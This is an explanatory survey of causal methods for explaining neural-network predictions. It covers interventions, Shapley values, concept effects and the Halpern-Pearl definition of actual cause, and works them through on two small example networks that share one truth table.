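# Causal explanations of neural networks: their internal logic, and the link between explanation and prediction

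## Causal models and two small example networks

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to explain to people why a machine-learning system produced a given output. Most of these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan application, into another number or list of numbers through many small steps of arithmetic. Each step, called a unit, multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a real network, training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The network's final output for a given input is called its prediction, whether it is a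 forecast or a label such as "cat" for a photograph.

In this field, an explanation is anything that accompanies a prediction to help make sense of it, such as a score for each input, a heat map over an image, a few sentences of reasoning, or a diagram of the network's inner workings. Explanations are needed because someone with the network's file can read every weight, of which there may be billions, and still not know what rule the network follows.

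Researchers use causal theory to study explanations of neural networks for two purposes. Some treat a network's inputs and internal units as causes of its prediction, and try to work out the logic that leads from them to the prediction. Others treat the explanation as an effect, and ask whether it has any causal connection to the prediction it accompanies. Both groups rely on the same few definitions.

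### Causes as equations

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by an equation from its direct causes and from outside factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* illustrates this with a gas grill, which takes three equations:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). Every other variable is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The outside factors are whether someone connects the gas, turns the knob, presses the igniter and puts meat on the grill. Their values determine all the others. For example, if the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill, then the flame is 3 and the meat is well done. The causal graph has an arrow from each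 variable to every variable whose equation contains it.

The equations so far are only arithmetic, and the rule for interventions makes them causal. An intervention, written do(X = x), forces the variable X to the value x regardless of its usual causes. We find its result by replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving all the other equations unchanged. Under do(flame = 1), the meat comes out rare while the gas level stays at 3. Someone who merely observes a low flame can infer that the knob is set to low, but a cook who forces the flame low learns nothing about the knob from it.

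A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. "Had the flame been low, the meat would have been rare" is true of the grill above. *Position* (Karimi, 2026), which argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise", gives the standard recipe for checking such claims. The steps are to infer the outside factors from what happened, make the intervention, and then compute the outcome with those same outside factors.

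A treatment effect is the difference in an outcome between setting a variable to one value and setting it to another, for one case or averaged over many. Raising the flame from 1 to 3 changes doneness by 2 steps when there is meat on the grill and by 0 when there is none. A drug trial that assigns pills by coin flip estimates the average effect, since no patient can both take the pill and not take it.

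A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. The effect through a mediator is indirect, and the rest is direct. In the grill, the flame is a mediator, and the gas level affects the meat only through it, so the gas has no direct effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives an example with both kinds of effect. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The harm and the benefit could nearly cancel, leaving a total effect near zero even if the direct harm is real.

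The natural direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. In Pearl's main example, a drug gives people headaches, for which they take aspirin, which in turn may change how well the drug works. The natural direct effect is the effect of giving the drug while holding aspirin at the amount the patient would take without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug but giving as much aspirin as the patient would have taken with it. A patient might take aspirin only when on the drug, and need both the drug and aspirin to recover. This patient recovers with the drug but not without it, so the total effect is 1. The direct effect is 0 because the patient gets the drug without aspirin, and the indirect effect is 0 because the patient gets aspirin without the drug.

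The total effect of 1 thus splits into a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 0. This cannot happen in a linear model, where influences add, but it can happen in neural networks, which are not linear. The direct effect also depends on the value at which the mediator is held. If we fix the aspirin at "yes" for everybody, the drug's direct effect on this patient is 1 instead of 0. Pearl calls an effect measured this way a controlled direct effect.

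In medicine, the natural versions mostly cannot be measured. To learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment, a doctor would have to treat the patient, and could then no longer observe that patient untreated.

### A trained network is already a causal model

That difficulty disappears with a neural network, because anyone can run the same input twice. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of a language model with 7 billion weights, that "the compute graph is the causal graph". The input corresponds to the outside factors, and the variables are the output and the values of the units. Each unit's arithmetic is its equation, and an arrow runs from one unit to another wherever the first unit's value feeds into the second. To intervene, a researcher overwrites a value partway through a run and lets the remaining steps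 proceed.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small case in full. An input X passes through two hidden layers to an output Y:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

This model is deterministic, so the input and the intervention together determine every later value. Randomness enters only through the choice of which inputs and interventions to try. A network that does use random noise, such as an image generator, needs only an extra outside factor for the noise. In 2019, *Neural Network Attributions* already treated a network as a structural causal model to compute the average effect of an input on the output.

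McGrath and colleagues describe causal analysis of a trained network as almost the opposite of most real-world causal analysis. The researcher knows the whole model for certain, can run long chains of interventions quickly, and can read every variable at once, whereas an epidemiologist doesn't know the equations, can rarely or never intervene, and measures only a few of the variables. Karimi's recipe for counterfactuals also gets shorter, because its first step, inferring the outside factors, is trivial when the only outside factor is an input that the researcher typed in.

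The arrows in a network's causal graph are already known from its architecture. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that interventions in the real world test an unknown causal model, whereas interventions on single neurons in a network show a link to all the neurons downstream and so just reproduce its architecture. Apart from the inputs and outputs, the variables in a network come without names, so researchers still have to discover what they mean. It also remains unclear which groupings of units are the right ones to study. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives every neuron in a layer its own node in the graph. McGrath and colleagues work with whole layers, and concede that this is probably too coarse.

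That choice affects what counts as a direct cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one variable can be a direct cause of another relative to one set of variables, but not once a variable that lies between them is added. *Causal Learning for Socially Responsible AI* (Cheng, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2021) describes the coarsest choice, which removes all the hidden units and leaves only inputs and output. The fine and coarse models are both correct causal models of the same network, but they are used to answer different questions. Much of the research on internal logic is a search, under the name of causal abstraction, for a model in between that is small enough to read and detailed enough to be informative.

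### The network and the world

A causal model of the network is easy to confuse with a causal model of the world that produced its training data. The model of the world describes dependencies such as the effect of incomes on expenses or of diseases on symptoms. The network's own equations need not contain any of these dependencies. McGrath and colleagues state explicitly that they do not claim networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason causally.

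*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives an example where the two models return different answers to what sounds like one question. A bank's network scores loan applicants on five yes/no features: high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. One applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure or guarantor. The network gives this applicant a risk score of 0.66, and the bank treats scores of 0.5 or more as high risk. The question is whether the applicant would be low risk without the negative cashflow.

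Removing the negative cashflow from the form and leaving the other four entries unchanged lowers the score below 0.5, so the answer is yes if the question is about the network. But Strobel and colleagues assume a causal model of applicants in which unsecured exposure depends on cashflow. Given this applicant's background circumstances, removing the negative cashflow causes unsecured exposure. The network still classifies the altered applicant as high risk, so the answer is no for the applicant's actual prospects.

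The gap also appears outside toy cases. Strobel and colleagues studied a network that flags households in the main US food-aid program for review of possible benefit errors. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes they found per decision from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of those were spurious. They judged which causes were spurious using a model of the world they drew up from the program's regulations, so the 14.9% figure depends on that model's accuracy. A researcher who studies only the network doesn't have this problem, because the network's equations can be read directly.

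*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) joins the two models by adding arrows among the inputs, so that an input can affect the output both directly and by changing other inputs. Strobel and colleagues prefer to keep the models separate. They use the model of the world to determine which inputs can occur together, and treat the network as a fixed function that maps those inputs to a score.

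Karimi goes further and offers a proof that complete explanations require the true causal model. The proof counts an answer as accurate only if it matches that model, and it assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of his six types of question, so the premises nearly assume the conclusion. He defends the requirement as an ideal to aim at. His sorting of questions is still useful. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, while a question about internal architecture is about the network, and he grants that researchers already have an exact causal graph for questions about the network. A network's inner logic belongs to the causal model of the network, which is what "causal model" means from here on unless otherwise stated.

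### Two networks with one truth table

Real networks are too large to work through on paper, so this section uses two that can be written in a few lines. Both take three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1. Their weights are chosen by hand to make every step easy to follow.

Network A has two internal units:

- h1 = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- h2 = c

Network A outputs 1 if h1 + h2 is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The sum a + b − 1 is positive only when a and b are both 1, so h1 stands for "a AND b". The unit h2 copies c. If either unit is 1, the total is above 0.5, so the network computes (a AND b) OR c.

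Network B also has two:

- u1 = ReLU(1 − a − c)
- u2 = ReLU(1 − b − c)

The output is 1 if u1 + u2 is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The unit u1 is 1 exactly when a and c are both 0, which is when "a OR c" is false. Likewise, u2 is 1 exactly when "b OR c" is false. The output is 1 only if both units are 0, so the network computes (a OR c) AND (b OR c).

| a | b | c | h1 | h2 | Output of A | u1 | u2 | Output of B |
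|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs agree in all eight rows. When c is 1, h2 is 1, so network A outputs 1. Both alarms in network B are silent, so it outputs 1 too. When c is 0, network A outputs 1 only if h1 is 1, which requires a and b both to be 1. In network B the alarms become 1 − a and 1 − b, and both are silent only when a and b are both 1.

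The causal graphs, however, differ. The input c reaches the output only through h2 in network A, but by two routes in network B, one through u1 and one through u2. Removing the hidden units as Cheng and colleagues describe reduces both networks to the same causal model of three inputs and one output.

### Where to intervene

The easiest place to intervene is the input. A researcher sets c to 1 instead of 0, for example, and records the output. This requires no access to the inside of the network, so it works even on a commercial system that returns only answers. Networks A and B will always give identical results under this kind of intervention, because the table already lists every possible input.

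One can also intervene on a network's internal units while it runs. When a, b and c are all 0, both networks output 0. In network A, do(h1 = 1) raises the total to 1 and flips the output, though no input has changed. In network B, do(u1 = 0) turns off one alarm, but the other stays on and the output remains 0. Such interventions can distinguish the two networks, but they require access to the network's internals and some idea of which unit to change.

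The remaining place to intervene is the process that produces both the prediction and the explanation, which consists of the training, the resulting weights, and the method that generates the explanation. Changing something in this process tests whether the prediction and the explanation change together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 critique of the field, describes a 2018 experiment of this kind. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and found that saliency maps (explanations that score each part of an input for its importance to the prediction) could still look plausible.

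Replacing network A with network B leaves every prediction the same but changes the logic that produces it. If an explanation claims to describe that logic but stays the same after the replacement, it is wrong about at least one of the networks.

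## Changing inputs and measuring the change in output

The simplest intervention is to change one input, keep the others fixed, and measure how much the output changes. Most methods that score the importance of inputs are based on some version of this procedure. Examining the network's internals is worth the effort only if it reveals something this procedure cannot.

### The effect of one input

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, define the model intervention effect of a yes/no input in a single case. It is the prediction with the input set to 1, minus the prediction with the input set to 0, while every other input keeps its value. For the input c of the two example networks, this is

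f(a, b, 1) − f(a, b, 0)

The average model intervention effect is the mean of these differences over a dataset.

Network A computes (a AND b) OR c, so changing c changes the output unless a and b are both 1. The effect of c is 1 in three of the four combinations of a and b and 0 in the fourth, so its average effect is 3/4 if all combinations are equally common. Changing a changes the output only when b is 1 and c is 0, which is one of the four combinations of b and c, so the average effect of a is 1/4. The average effect of b is also 1/4, for the same reason. Network B has the same average effects because its outputs are the same.

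Averages can hide what happens in a particular case. When a, b and c are all 1, switching off c doesn't change the output because a and b together keep it at 1, and switching off a or b doesn't change it because c keeps it at 1. Each input therefore has an effect of zero, even though the output would be 0 if all three inputs were 0. Changing one input at a time misses causes that can substitute for each other, so finding them requires a more careful definition of what caused a single prediction.

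In 2019, *Neural Network Attributions* extended the average effect to inputs that can take any value in a range. It defines the average causal effect of setting an input x to the value α as

average output under do(x = α) − baseline

where the baseline is the same average taken over all the values x could be set to. For c in network A, the average output is 1 under do(c = 1) and 1/4 under do(c = 0), so the baseline is 5/8. The effects are +3/8 and −3/8, and the distance between them is the 3/4 from before.

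Running a large network on the whole dataset for every value of every input is slow, and with many inputs the estimates are noisy. The paper therefore uses an approximation for smooth networks. It takes the output at the average input, μ, and adds a correction:

f(μ) + ½ Tr(H Σ)

H holds the second derivatives of the network at μ, which describe how curved the function is there. Σ describes how the inputs vary together under the intervention. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of their product.

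Part of the case for averaging comes from the function *y* = *a* × *b*. Integrated Gradients, an older method, adds up the slopes of a function along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. With a baseline of (2, 2), the score for *a* is about 3.5 at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100), although *a* is 3 both times. *Neural Network Attributions* calls this difference misleading. But raising *a* from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when *b* is 5 and 100 when *b* is 100. Averaging discards this difference to produce a single score for *a* across the dataset.

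*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) measures changes in the network's error instead of its output. Schwab and Karlen hide an input by replacing it with zero or its average value, and count the rise in error as that input's contribution. They divide each rise by the sum of all the rises so that the scores add up to 1. The idea comes from the economist Clive Granger, who held that x causes y if y becomes harder to predict when x is missing from the available information. Measuring error requires knowing the right answer, so Schwab and Karlen train a second model to estimate the scores for new cases.

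They tested the scores on a classifier that tells gorillas from zebras. In 100 photographs, they blanked out the 30% of pixels with the highest scores. This lowered the classifier's confidence more than blanking out the pixels chosen by LIME, the best of the rival methods, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. But the scores are undefined for network A when all inputs are 1. Hiding any single input leaves the output correct, so every rise in error is zero and each score is zero divided by zero.

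### Sharing credit among inputs

Shapley values avoid giving every input a score of zero by changing inputs in combination. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. They became one of the most popular tools in explainable AI through SHAP, a software package that Lundberg and Lee released in 2017. The method starts from a baseline input and switches the inputs to their actual values one after another. Each input gets credit for the change in output when it is switched. Since the credit depends on the order, the method averages it over all possible orders.

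In this example, network A's inputs are all 1 and the baseline is all zeros. The table lists the credit each input receives in each of the six orders.

| Order of switching | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

In general, if v(S) is the output with only the inputs in the group S switched on, and n is the number of inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

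φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

summed over all groups S that leave out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The values always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, here 1 − 0 = 1.

Network B again yields 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The numbers also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the average output over all eight input combinations, which is 5/8, and inputs not yet switched on are 0 and 1 equally often, then the credit to share out is 3/8. Input c gets 5/24 and a and b get 2/24 each, so c's share falls from 67% to 56%.

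The main practical difficulty is the number of groups. Cheng, Xu and colleagues count n × 2^(m−1) model evaluations for the average Shapley value of a single input, given m inputs and n cases. With 20 inputs, that is more than half a million evaluations per case.

Shapley values also obscure how inputs combine. The scores of 1/6 for a and b don't show that the two matter only as a pair. *Counterfactual Explanability of Black-Box Prediction Models* (Gao and Zhao, 2025) proposes a measure that assigns values to interactions between inputs as well as to the inputs themselves. It can handle inputs that influence each other, given the causal graph that connects them.

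### When inputs depend on one another

Inputs in real data are rarely independent, and researchers disagree about how to compute Shapley values when inputs are dependent. Suppose a model forecasts bike rentals from season and temperature, and the method has fixed the temperature at 30 degrees but not the season. It then has to average the model's forecasts over possible seasons. Marginal Shapley values use the seasons of all days of the year, including winter, while conditional Shapley values use only the seasons of days when it was about 30 degrees.

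Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal values with a small example. A function has two yes/no inputs, and it returns the first and ignores the second. In the data, both inputs are 0 half of the time and both are 1 the other half. Suppose both are 1. Under the conditional method, fixing the second input at 1 means the first must also be 1, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. If the first input is already fixed, fixing the second adds nothing. The Shapley value averages over these two orders, so the second input gets 1/4 even though the function ignores it. Under the marginal method, fixing the second input doesn't change the expected output in either order, so its value is 0.

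Their general argument separates a feature of an object from the number someone enters into the program. An intervention on the program changes the number entered, and the other entries go on varying as they usually do. For any group of inputs T, this gives

E[output | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, other inputs)]

with the other inputs drawn from their ordinary distribution, which is what marginal values use. The formula requires no knowledge of how features influence each other in the world, only that inputs cause outputs. Janzing and colleagues find the main ideas already in a 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick, and also point to Zhao and Hastie's *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. SHAP's authors had called for conditional values in theory and used marginal ones as an easier approximation. In Janzing and colleagues' view, the shortcut was right all along, and attempts to "improve"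 it were a mistake.

They support this with experiments on linear functions, in which marginal values come closer than conditional ones to each input's true contribution. The experiments add little, because the true contribution is defined as an input's weight times the input's distance from its average, which is exactly what the marginal method computes for a linear function. The argument therefore depends on the example and the formula, which are enough to support it for questions about the program.

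Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that marginal values capture only direct effects. A genetic marker that causes disease through a chain of symptoms would get a value of zero if the model uses only the symptoms, which isn't how people normally assign causes. Causal Shapley values are instead computed by intervening on inputs in a causal model of the world. Fixing the season then changes the distribution of temperatures, but not the other way round.

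"Causal Shapley Values" works through a model that ignores season and predicts β × temperature, with both variables measured as deviations from their averages. A season value of s shifts the expected temperature by α × s. Marginal Shapley values give all the credit to temperature. Causal Shapley values give ½ × α × β × s to season and the rest to temperature. The factor of ½ comes from averaging over the two orders in which the method can fix the variables, since season gets credit for its indirect effect only when it is fixed first.

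Conditional values happen to split the credit the same way here, but Heskes and colleagues show that they fail when the causal arrow is reversed. If hotel occupancy depends on season, which also drives temperature, changing the temperature would not affect occupancy. Conditional values still give temperature part of the credit because it is correlated with season.

Heskes and colleagues then trained a model on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. October 10 and December 3, 2012, both had temperatures of about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explain the two predictions almost identically, by temperature. Causal Shapley values differ between the two days, because 13 degrees is cool for early October and mild for December. The user has to supply only a rough causal order (here, long-term trend before season before weather)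 and a judgement about whether variables at the same level influence each other or share a hidden cause. The paper leaves user studies to later work, so it doesn't show whether people find causal Shapley values more helpful.

Both sides accept that causal Shapley values can credit an input that the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues regard this as an error, while Heskes and colleagues regard it as the purpose of the method. A planner who wants to know why the forecast is high in July may want to hear about the season. But that answer would mislead someone who wants to know what the program computes, since no step of the program in the worked example involves season. Marginal values are the right choice for explaining a network's internal logic. The dispute continues in newer papers such as *cc-Shapley* (2026), which claims in its subtitle that measuring feature importance "needs causal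 context".

Another advantage of the causal version is that its direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect. Natural direct and indirect effects can fall short of the total because each is measured from the baseline. In Pearl's example of the drug and the aspirin, both were 0 while the total effect was 1. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* defines its average direct and indirect effects in the same way, so they can fall short too. Heskes and colleagues instead measure the indirect effect after the input has already changed. In the drug example, this is the effect aspirin adds for a patient who is already on the drug, which is 1.

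### From the model to the world

A marginal effect describes the program, but people often read it as a discovery about the world. A model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales will forecast more drownings if someone types in a higher sales figure, and yet ice cream drowns nobody. Cheng, Xu and colleagues, who use this example, prove a theorem about when such a reading is correct. It requires four things:

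- the data leave out no relevant variable
- no input is itself an effect of the outcome
- the data contain exactly the statistical independences that the true causal graph implies
- the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly

According to the theorem, an input has a non-zero average model intervention effect under these conditions if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome. This is because once all the direct causes are known, no other earlier variable helps to predict the outcome, so an exact model gives the others no influence. If the data included temperature, the effect of ice-cream sales would drop to zero. The effects of indirect causes also drop to zero if the inputs include everything those causes act through. The advantage over causal Shapley values is that the user needs to know only which inputs come before the outcome, not the order of the inputs themselves.

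Averaging the effects leaves a gap in the theorem. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points in men and lowers it by 20 in women, and the data contain equally many of each. The treatment is a direct cause of recovery, but its average effect is zero. The third condition would exclude this case only if treatment and recovery were also unrelated in the data, but they can still be related, for instance if men receive the treatment more often and recover more often anyway. Checking the effects case by case, not just on average, reveals the problem.

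To test the theorem, Cheng, Xu and colleagues generated data from random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables. They trained two standard models, logistic regression and random forests, and checked how well the inputs with non-zero effects matched the true direct causes. Agreement averaged above 90% when no variables were hidden, but fell when they hid direct causes that had no visible parent or effect among the inputs. In graphs with 40 variables, agreement for logistic regression was 83% with two such causes hidden and 70% with six. The printed formula for agreement cannot produce a value below 100%, so these figures are presumably the share of true causes found, which would not account for false positives.

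When the data omit a relevant variable, the main danger is false positives. Suppose an infection sends people to hospital, and the data include thermometer readings and room temperatures but not whether someone is infected. Infection and a hot room both raise the reading. At any given reading, infection is less likely if the room is hotter, so an accurate model will predict fewer admissions if the room temperature is increased and the reading is kept the same. The measured effect of room temperature is therefore non-zero, even though room temperature doesn't cause admissions.

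Cheng, Xu and colleagues prove that false positives can arise in three ways when every hidden cause has a visible parent or effect. A simple check detects the type in the thermometer case, because room temperature on its own is unrelated to hospital admissions. Longer chains of hidden common causes can produce false positives that pass the check, though these were uncommon in the random graphs.

The theorem is perhaps most useful for choosing between models. On simulated car-insurance data, logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost of a claim with 98.6% accuracy. In the logistic regression, the six largest average effects all came from direct causes of the cost, such as damage to the car. In the random forest, the fourth and fifth largest came from the severity of the accident, which is not a direct cause. An expert who knows the direct causes would therefore have a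 reason to prefer the logistic regression, even though the two models are equally accurate.

### Concepts instead of pixels

Changing one pixel of an image almost never affects a classifier's output, but changing the lighting or background, which alters thousands of pixels at once, can affect it a lot. In 2019 Goyal and colleagues introduced the causal concept effect, which compares a classifier's predictions with and without a concept that people can name. Feder and colleagues later applied the idea to text, and researchers now also use concept effects to check the explanations that language models write.

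To measure the effect of a concept, the concept has to change while the rest of the image stays the same. Photographs that happen to contain the concept will differ in other ways from photographs that don't, so comparing the two sets isn't enough. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2025) describes how users informally ran such a test on Google's image-labelling service. The service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the skin in the same picture, the label became "monocular". Google apologised and changed the system, but denied that there was evidence of systemic bias.

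Sani and colleagues address the case where nobody can edit the images. An auditor has a collection of images, human annotations that list the concepts in each one, and the network's predictions. Sani and colleagues try to recover which concepts cause the predictions from these alone. But the annotations may leave out a concept that matters, and then even causally informed Shapley values can be wrong. In one of their examples, this value is zero for a concept that does influence the output, only because a related concept is missing from the list.

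They use FCI, an established algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link whenever the two variables are statistically independent, either outright or once some of the others are known. The pattern of independences then determines the direction of some of the remaining links. The user also specifies that a prediction cannot cause the content of an image. The algorithm classifies each concept as a cause of the prediction, a possible cause, a concept that only shares a hidden cause with the prediction, or irrelevant.

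In a simulation, Sani and colleagues generated images with circles, triangles, horizontal bars and vertical bars, and built a classifier whose output depended only on the two kinds of bar. Horizontal bars and circles each made triangles more likely. They then deleted horizontal bars from the annotations, so the algorithm had no data on a shared cause of triangles and the output.

Circles make the hidden cause detectable. They are unrelated to the classifier's output across all images, but related to it among images with a triangle, because a triangle without a circle was probably caused by a horizontal bar, which also affects the output. If triangles caused the output, circles would be related to it across all images, since they make triangles more common. FCI correctly concluded that triangles are not a cause of the output, that they share a hidden cause with it, and that vertical bars are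 a possible cause. A method that only measures association would have rated triangles as important.

Results on real images are harder to judge because nobody knows the right answer. Sani and colleagues trained a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays, using 239 images for training and testing combined, and it reached about 75% accuracy. From seven findings in the radiologists' reports, FCI identified collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid as likely causes of the detector's output, and it mostly ruled out masses and nodules. These results make medical sense, but the radiologists had reported no findings at all for the images without pneumonia, so the data cannot be used to tell how the detector would respond to fluid in the lungs of a patient without pneumonia. A second experiment, on birds, is even less informative because the 2023 version of the paper lists the most stable causes as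 size, eye colour and bill shape in one passage and as wing shape and wing pattern in another.

### Altered inputs that never occur

One advantage of working from existing images is that every image is real. Changing one input while leaving the others alone can create cases that never occur, such as a 30-degree day in January, and the network's output for these cases may have little to do with how it behaves in use.

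In the small networks, average effects can depend heavily on such cases. Suppose that a and b are always equal in the data. Then (a AND b) OR c gives the same output as the simpler rule a OR c on every input that occurs, and training could produce either one. If the remaining combinations are equally common, the average effect in network A is 1/4 for both a and b, whereas in a network that computes a OR c it is 1/2 for a and 0 for b. The difference comes entirely from inputs in which a and b disagree, which never occur in the data.

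The two networks do follow different rules, and Janzing and colleagues' marginal values are meant to detect that difference. But nothing in training determines what a large network does on impossible combinations of inputs, so its output there may follow no rule worth explaining. Conditional values avoid these combinations, but they credit inputs that the network ignores. With a model of the world, one can rule out impossible combinations directly, as Strobel and colleagues did for the food-aid network.

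The problem is worse for images, because the usual way to remove part of a photograph is to cover it with a grey patch or noise, and the covering itself may cause a drop in confidence. A better replacement would make the result look like a real photograph, so researchers have turned to generative models, which can create such images. Some use these models to fill in the covered region with plausible content. Newer models can also edit a whole image from a written instruction.

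Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use such an editor to change one property of a photograph in small steps, for example by darkening an animal's fur. They produce the series of images by raising a setting that controls how strongly the editor follows the instruction. They then run the classifier on each image and compute the average size of the change in its output per step, which they call the expected property gradient magnitude. A score of 0.01 means an average change of one percentage point per step. To rule out noise, they compare the score with scores from 10,000 random reorderings of the same outputs.

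Changing an input in steps can reveal an effect that comparing only the two endpoints would miss. For example, an age classifier's estimate may rise as the hair in a photograph turns from brown to grey, then fall as it turns platinum white, a fashionable colour among young people. The estimates for the first and last images could then be nearly the same. Penzel and Denzler present their score as an extension of the causal concept effect to such gradual changes.

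They tested it on three classifiers that tell cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary photographs, one from dark cats and light dogs only, and one from light cats and dark dogs only. The second scored 94% on test images with the same colouring as its training images and 46% on images with the colours swapped, so it relied on fur colour. The table gives the scores for edits to a single photograph of a dog.

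| Training images | Score for fur colour | Score for background | Does darkening the fur flip the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | Yes |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | Yes |

Fur colour matters far more than background for all three classifiers. But the ordinary classifier's score is only about a tenth lower than those of the biased ones, so the score barely distinguishes them. All six scores also passed the test against random reorderings, so passing it doesn't identify which properties matter in practice. Only the biased classifiers' predictions flip. Penzel and Denzler found the same pattern when they repeated the fur edits on ten photographs of cats.

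The score worked better on skin lesions. In some public collections of skin images, colourful patches appear mostly next to harmless moles, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign of health. Penzel and Denzler trained classifiers with and without this bias, then pasted patches into ten images of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For ResNet18, a standard network, the score was 0.00531 with the biased training and 0.00061 without it. The patches led the biased network to classify melanomas as healthy. No generative model was necessary because a pasted patch looks much like a real one.

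An intervention can also change the physical object being photographed. Penzel and Denzler put a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed them from all sides, then measured how well CLIP, a model that matches images with text, connected each photograph with the right description. The match was best when the toys stood sideways and worst when they faced towards the camera or away from it. The photographs are real and the toy stays the same, so any change in the output comes from the rotation. Most properties are harder to change by hand, so the editing models remain attractive.

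However, an editing model may change more than it was asked to, because it learned from data in which properties occur together. If dark fur is typical of certain breeds in its training images, an instruction to darken the fur could also change the shape of the ears, and the measured effect would then combine both changes. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge this, citing a theorem that observational data generally isn't enough to answer questions about interventions. They point out that their editor learned partly from artificially edited pairs of images, and that users can inspect the results and discard the bad ones. Some of their own edits did fail. But inspection catches only errors that people can see, and image classifiers are known to fail on changes that seem minor to humans, so an edit that looks clean may still have altered something that affects the network's output.

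## Which inputs actually caused a single prediction

When a, b and c are all 1 in the example networks, changing any one input alone does not change the output. This is called overdetermination, where several causes are present and each is enough on its own to produce the outcome. Here c is enough, and so is the pair a and b. All three inputs therefore fail the "but-for" test that courts often use, under which something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it.

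### A definition of actual cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more careful definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. The version below comes from Halpern (2015), *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. A set of variables X with the values x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X did have the values x, and the outcome did occur.
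- AC2: Setting X to some other values x′, while holding some set W of other variables at the values they actually had, prevents the outcome. W can be empty.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

The set W is called a contingency. For the example networks at a = b = c = 1, there are seven candidate causes:

| Inputs changed to 0 | Output | Actual cause? |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | No |
| b | 1 | No |
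| c | 1 | No |
| a and b | 1 | No |
| a and c | 0 | Yes |
| b and c | 0 | Yes |
| a, b and c | 0 | No, because changing a and c is enough |

The actual causes are therefore {a, c} and {b, c}. They are the same for both networks, whose outputs never differ.

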